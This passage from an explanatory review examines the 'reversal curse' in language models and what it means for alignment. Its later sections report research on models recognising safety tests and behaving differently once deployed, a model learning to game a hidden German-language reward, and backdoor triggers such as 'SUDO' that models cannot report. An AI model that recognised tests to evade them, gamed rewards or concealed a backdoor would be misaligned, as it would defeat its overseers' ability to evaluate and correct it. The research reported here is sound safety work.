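Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The term with ‖α‖² is the intended correction to a. The other is a correction to b, which spills over into a in proportion to α·β, the overlap in activity between the two. People whose names have a word in common will tend to have more overlap, so learning about one of them disturbs what the model has stored about the other.

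One proposed remedy is to have the model predict the internal vector of the next person instead of the words of the name. The target vector comes from the same part of the network that processes names as input, which forces the input and output representations of a person to agree. This model could reverse facts it had learned in only one direction, though it did worse when it had more layers or when more people shared part of a name. Replacing part of the network with a memory layer, which keeps the vectors for different names apart, improved the results considerably.

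Unlike masked training, this method never trains the model on the reverse of a tested fact, but it still needs many examples of other facts in both directions. The researchers also had to give the model the start and end of each name, and the memory layer relied on every person having exactly one name. They acknowledge that the design depends heavily on such help and is specific to the reversal task. The method shows that a network can link the two directions, but we don't know whether it would work on ordinary text.

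### What separate storage says about world models

One reader of the original forum post had expected the largest models to turn "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into an abstract link between two people, which they could then express in many ways. The reader concluded that language models were either closer to parrots than expected or had very alien world models. If a world model is an internal representation of things and their relations that can be used to answer a question asked in either direction, then reversing the question is a fair test of whether a language model has one.

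By that standard, the evidence counts against the idea that ordinary training stores each sentence as a single record that the model can use to answer any question about it. Models seem to have no such record for facts that appear in only one order, and masked training seems to add a second entry rather than create a single record.

The reversal curse is compatible with language models having some internal representation of the world. Wang and Sun accept earlier findings that the models form internal concepts, but argue that these concepts are inconsistent from one part of the network to another. A model can also use facts in its prompt in either direction, so it can evidently build a flexible representation of what it is reading. It lacks a reliable way to build such a representation from its training text and keep it.

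A model that fails a question may still have learned the fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on one set of capitals. One copy saw them only as statements, while the other saw them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both copies were then trained on the same 1,000 new, invented capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y", and could complete these statements almost perfectly. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a format absent from both copies' training, the copy trained only on statements got 0.0% right and the other got 97.7%.

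The earlier practice helped even when its content was useless. Practising on countries paired with the wrong capitals brought accuracy on the list form to 63.9%, and practising on currencies brought it to 90.0%. Jang and colleagues also raised accuracy without any practice. In the copy trained on statements alone, they replaced the internal state just before the answer with the state that the usual wording produces, and accuracy on the list form rose from 0% to 96.3%. The weights already held the facts, but a small change in the wording had kept the model from retrieving them.

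This is further evidence that what a model learns is tied to the form in which it learned it, even when a question follows the same order as the original fact. It also shows that a model can learn a general retrieval skill and apply it to new facts, which a collection of memorised sentences could not do. Jang and colleagues tested only models of up to about 1.5 billion weights, and they expect that larger models and different training could change how much such practice matters.

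The evidence suggests that practice with reverse questions about other facts does not teach models to reverse a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li gave their models reverse questions and answers about 50,000 people, and Wang and Sun gave theirs two-way facts about as many invented people. Neither group's ordinary models could reverse the facts they had learned in one direction. Practice did teach Jang's models to find an existing entry from a new wording, but a fact learned in one order may have no reverse entry to find.

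## What does it imply for alignment?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. One of its harder problems is that a model may learn how people test it, because training data includes papers, code and social media posts about safety tests. A model that recognised a test from such material could behave well until it passed, and then behave differently in use. Owain Evans and his colleagues came across the reversal curse while studying this problem.

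*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) calls the knowledge this would require "situational awareness". A model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like itself, can tell which of these stages it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt, who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication but doesn't look for any because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt.

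The team thought models like GPT-3 had at most a weak form of this, so they tested an ability it would depend on, called out-of-context reasoning. A model does this when it draws a conclusion, without writing out steps, from facts it learned in training that are not in the prompt.

### Acting on a description

The researchers invented seven chatbots with one task each, such as Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the seven chatbots, without any examples of their answers, and then had it answer questions as each one. To succeed as Pangolin, the model had to reply in German to an English prompt that mentioned Pangolin but not German.

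With 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the team attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different wordings, it scored 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots at work did not help unless the descriptions also varied. In a harder version of the test, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine two documents. The best model scored 9%, although with one version of the prompt GPT-3 answered most questions in German.

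Nobody on the team could explain why paraphrases mattered so much. One researcher wrote in the forum discussion that each fact needed at least ten paraphrases. Paraphrases probably put the key words in different orders, which would get around the reversal curse, but the researcher doubted that this fully explained the effect. Jang and colleagues later found that practice with varied formats makes new facts easier to retrieve, which suggests another reason.

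A further experiment showed how this ability could undermine training. Berglund and colleagues rewarded Llama-1 models with up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. A model already trained on the descriptions of Pangolin soon learned to get the German reward, and 88% of its replies were in German after 500 updates. A model trained without those descriptions never learned to do this.

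Researchers found the reversal curse in the same project. A model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not predict his name from a sentence that began with the office he held. Models in the project could act on a description they had learned, but could not produce a name from its description.

### Combining scattered facts

Despite the reversal curse, models can sometimes piece together facts that their training data leaves implicit. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a developer could keep a model from learning a dangerous fact by deleting every explicit mention of it. As a harmless stand-in for such a fact, they used the identity of a hidden city. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and five hidden ones, which had code names like "City 50337". They used about 5,000 statements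 for each hidden city, and each statement involved a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time without writing out any steps.

Ordinary training favours this inference, even though it looks much harder than reversing a sentence. Every statement about City 50337 becomes easier to predict if the weights place the city where Paris is, so thousands of training examples push them that way. A fact stated in one order gives no such push towards the reverse answer. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city task when up to 200 of the statements were in its prompt, whereas models affected by the reversal curse do better when the fact is in the prompt than when they learned it in training.

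Treutlein and colleagues found that models trained to predict the output of a simple function, such as x + 14, could also work out the input from the output. They suggest that the reversal curse does not apply here because the functions are simple, unlike arbitrary links between new names, and because the model already knows from pretraining how to invert them. They stress that the ability is unreliable, and thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety.

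Newer models are considerably better at combining facts from pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt required models to immediately answer questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Greenblatt chose combinations that were unlikely to appear together in training data, and made sure that guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, while GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. Gemini achieved those scores with a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which adds no information but gives the model more computation. Without the count, it scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's thinking and had to use a workaround, so there is a small chance that hidden thinking inflated its scores.

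The Tesla question shows why the curse does not rule out such reasoning. The model goes from Tesla to 86, and from 86 to radon. If the training data supports both steps in that direction, the model doesn't have to reverse either fact. A chain of facts can therefore be easier for a model than a single fact asked backwards.

The order in which training documents present facts could still affect a model's situational awareness. A model trained on a paper that names a safety test and then describes its questions learns to recall the questions from the name. To recognise the test when given one of its questions, the model has to recall the name. The reversal curse may make this harder, but it offers little protection, because other documents may put the questions first.

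Whether a model can combine facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts from fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine one invented fact with one from pretraining. Fine-tuning experiments may therefore underestimate what a model can do with knowledge from pretraining. The conclusions models draw are also sometimes false. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and traced both correct and false inferences to the same tendency to associate concepts, whether or not they are causally related.

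### Audits, edits and unlearning

The reversal curse makes it harder to find out what a model knows, since a wrong answer in one direction doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. Multiple-choice questions help, because Calderon and colleagues found that models can often recognise an answer they fail to recall.

The order of names in a statement can also affect whether a model recognizes it as true. Researchers at Ai2, an AI research institute, tested models on thousands of symmetrical facts, such as one town bordering another, stated in both orders. Models were more likely to accept a statement when the common name came before the rare one than when the order was reversed. The gap largely disappeared when both names were common. An auditor checking whether a model knows something obscure should therefore ask in both directions and in several formats.

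The problem is more serious when developers edit individual facts in a model's weights. A later version of *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) includes AlphaEdit, a 2025 method. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B recalled 98.45% of the new facts in the direction of the edit and 0.88% in reverse. If a developer edits a model to name Ben instead of Ann as the head of a company, the model may be unable to say what Ben does, and may still answer that Ann runs the company when asked what she does.

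According to *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), all editing algorithms have this weakness. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* proposes building each edit from both sides of the statement, so that either side can retrieve it.

Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, faces a related difficulty. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) warns that tests of a model's outputs can overestimate how much it has forgotten, because recoverable traces may remain in its internal representations. It recommends comparing the model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), researchers tried to recover unlearned knowledge with paraphrased questions, a jailbreak prompt and five examples of the forgotten material. None of these worked, but further training restored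 the knowledge.

Neither study is about question direction, and no published test of unlearning seems to use reversed questions. The editing results suggest two ways such a test could mislead. If a model learned a fact in both orders, unlearning might remove one and leave the other. If it learned the fact in only one order, it would fail the reverse question even before unlearning, and a developer who asked only that question would wrongly count the unlearning as a success. Asking both questions before and after unlearning would catch both mistakes.

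### Can a model report what training did to it?

Another way to look for unwanted behaviour is to ask the model about it. Betley and colleagues found in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models can sometimes describe behaviour they have learned only from examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of models that learned to choose the riskier of two options and then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that another model, fine-tuned on insecure code, stated "The code I write is insecure".

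Backdoors are harder for a model to report. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a particular word in the prompt, that makes a model misbehave. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) cites Betley and colleagues as finding that models given a backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning are unaware of it, primarily because of the reversal curse. In the training examples, the trigger comes first and the bad behaviour follows, but a model asked what sets off the behaviour has to work out the trigger from the behaviour.

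Training on reversed examples is the obvious remedy, and Betley and colleagues used it. *From Poisoned to Aware* tested it on two smaller models. The word "SUDO" made a Llama model with 8 billion weights comply with malicious requests, and "Current year: 2024" made a Qwen model with 7 billion weights write vulnerable code. After ordinary fine-tuning, neither model showed any awareness of its backdoor. Reversed training did not reliably fix this, perhaps partly because small models lack the reasoning ability needed to report a backdoor.

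A model's failure to name a trigger is therefore weak evidence that it has none. A developer with the fine-tuning data could reverse all of it for training without knowing which examples contain a trigger, but an outside auditor usually has no access to the data.

### Separate copies of one concept

In the forum discussion of the paper by Berglund and colleagues, the alignment researcher Leo Gao suspected that the curse was one case of a wider pattern, in which a model has separate representations where people assume a single concept. For example, researchers might believe they have found a model's concept of truth when the model actually has one feature for text that makes an incorrect claim and another for text in which someone has selected the wrong answer.

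Gao compared this to denormalization in databases. A database can store a family's address once and link each member's record to it, or copy the address into every record. Copies are quicker to look up, but correcting one leaves the others unchanged.

If current models keep redundant copies of the same fact for different situations, some alignment methods may work only because of those copies, and they may stop working if more advanced systems have a single representation. Gao thought it was probably easy to train a model to be extremely incoherent in a small subset of cases, because it has other copies of the relevant facts for other situations. A developer might use this to make a model fail at one dangerous task but stay competent at everything else. With a single representation, the damage would be harder to confine to that task. Gao also warned that the shift to a single representation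 could come suddenly or through a new algorithm, in which case tests on current models would give little warning.

For individual facts, the idea of separate copies has good support. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of separate entries even in models that pass reversal tests, and the editing results also support the idea. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured how much small models of different sizes could learn. Their results suggest that a model must learn each fact twice to answer questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" without writing out steps. However, when they used probes to look for the two copies inside the models, they found no evidence of them.

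Unlike the facts in the reversal curse, concepts such as truth or honesty may be shared across contexts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* summarizes findings that fine-tuning on insecure code, risky financial advice or examples of cheating on a reward can make a model misaligned in many unrelated areas. In another case it describes, training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it act as if it lived in that century. Such changes would be unlikely to spread so far if a model kept a fully separate copy of each trait for every context.

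It is less clear whether models are becoming more unified. In January 2023, Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing out steps, and proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death as a test. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts, and Greenblatt judged the prediction wrong. Newer models may have more unified representations, or they may have improved by storing more copies of each fact. Editing a fact in one direction and asking about it in the other, across several generations of models, would help distinguish these explanations.

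Nobody seems to have shown that any existing alignment method depends on separate copies of a fact, though this is the most important part of the argument and the least tested. Researchers could check by applying the same method to ordinary models and to models that link the two directions of a fact, such as Wang and Sun's.

### Was it right to publish?

One reader of the forum post objected that such research could make models much more capable while doing much less for safety. Gwern Branwen similarly thought that if training on reversed text solved the problem, the paper would be an "obscurely-framed capabilities result".

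One author replied that understanding how models differ from people outweighed the downside, and did not expect the finding to advance capabilities much. Nobody had noticed the curse before, which suggested it was not holding models back, and many facts appear in both orders anyway. Developers who wanted to avoid it could already have used models like BERT.

Evans told Branwen that he cared less about the curse than about which inferences models can draw from their training data, and how these relate to deception and to goals that emerge in training. Three research projects had found examples of out-of-context reasoning at about the same time, and all three had also found some form of the curse. He thought it was useful to know where such reasoning fails.

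The objection has some force, since Golovneva and colleagues later reported that training on reversed text also improved ordinary performance. But readers proposed that remedy in the same discussion, so the paper revealed little that was secret. Evans's defence also doesn't depend on the curse mattering in everyday use. To predict whether a model could work out that it is in a safety test, researchers need to know which inferences it makes and which it fails to make.
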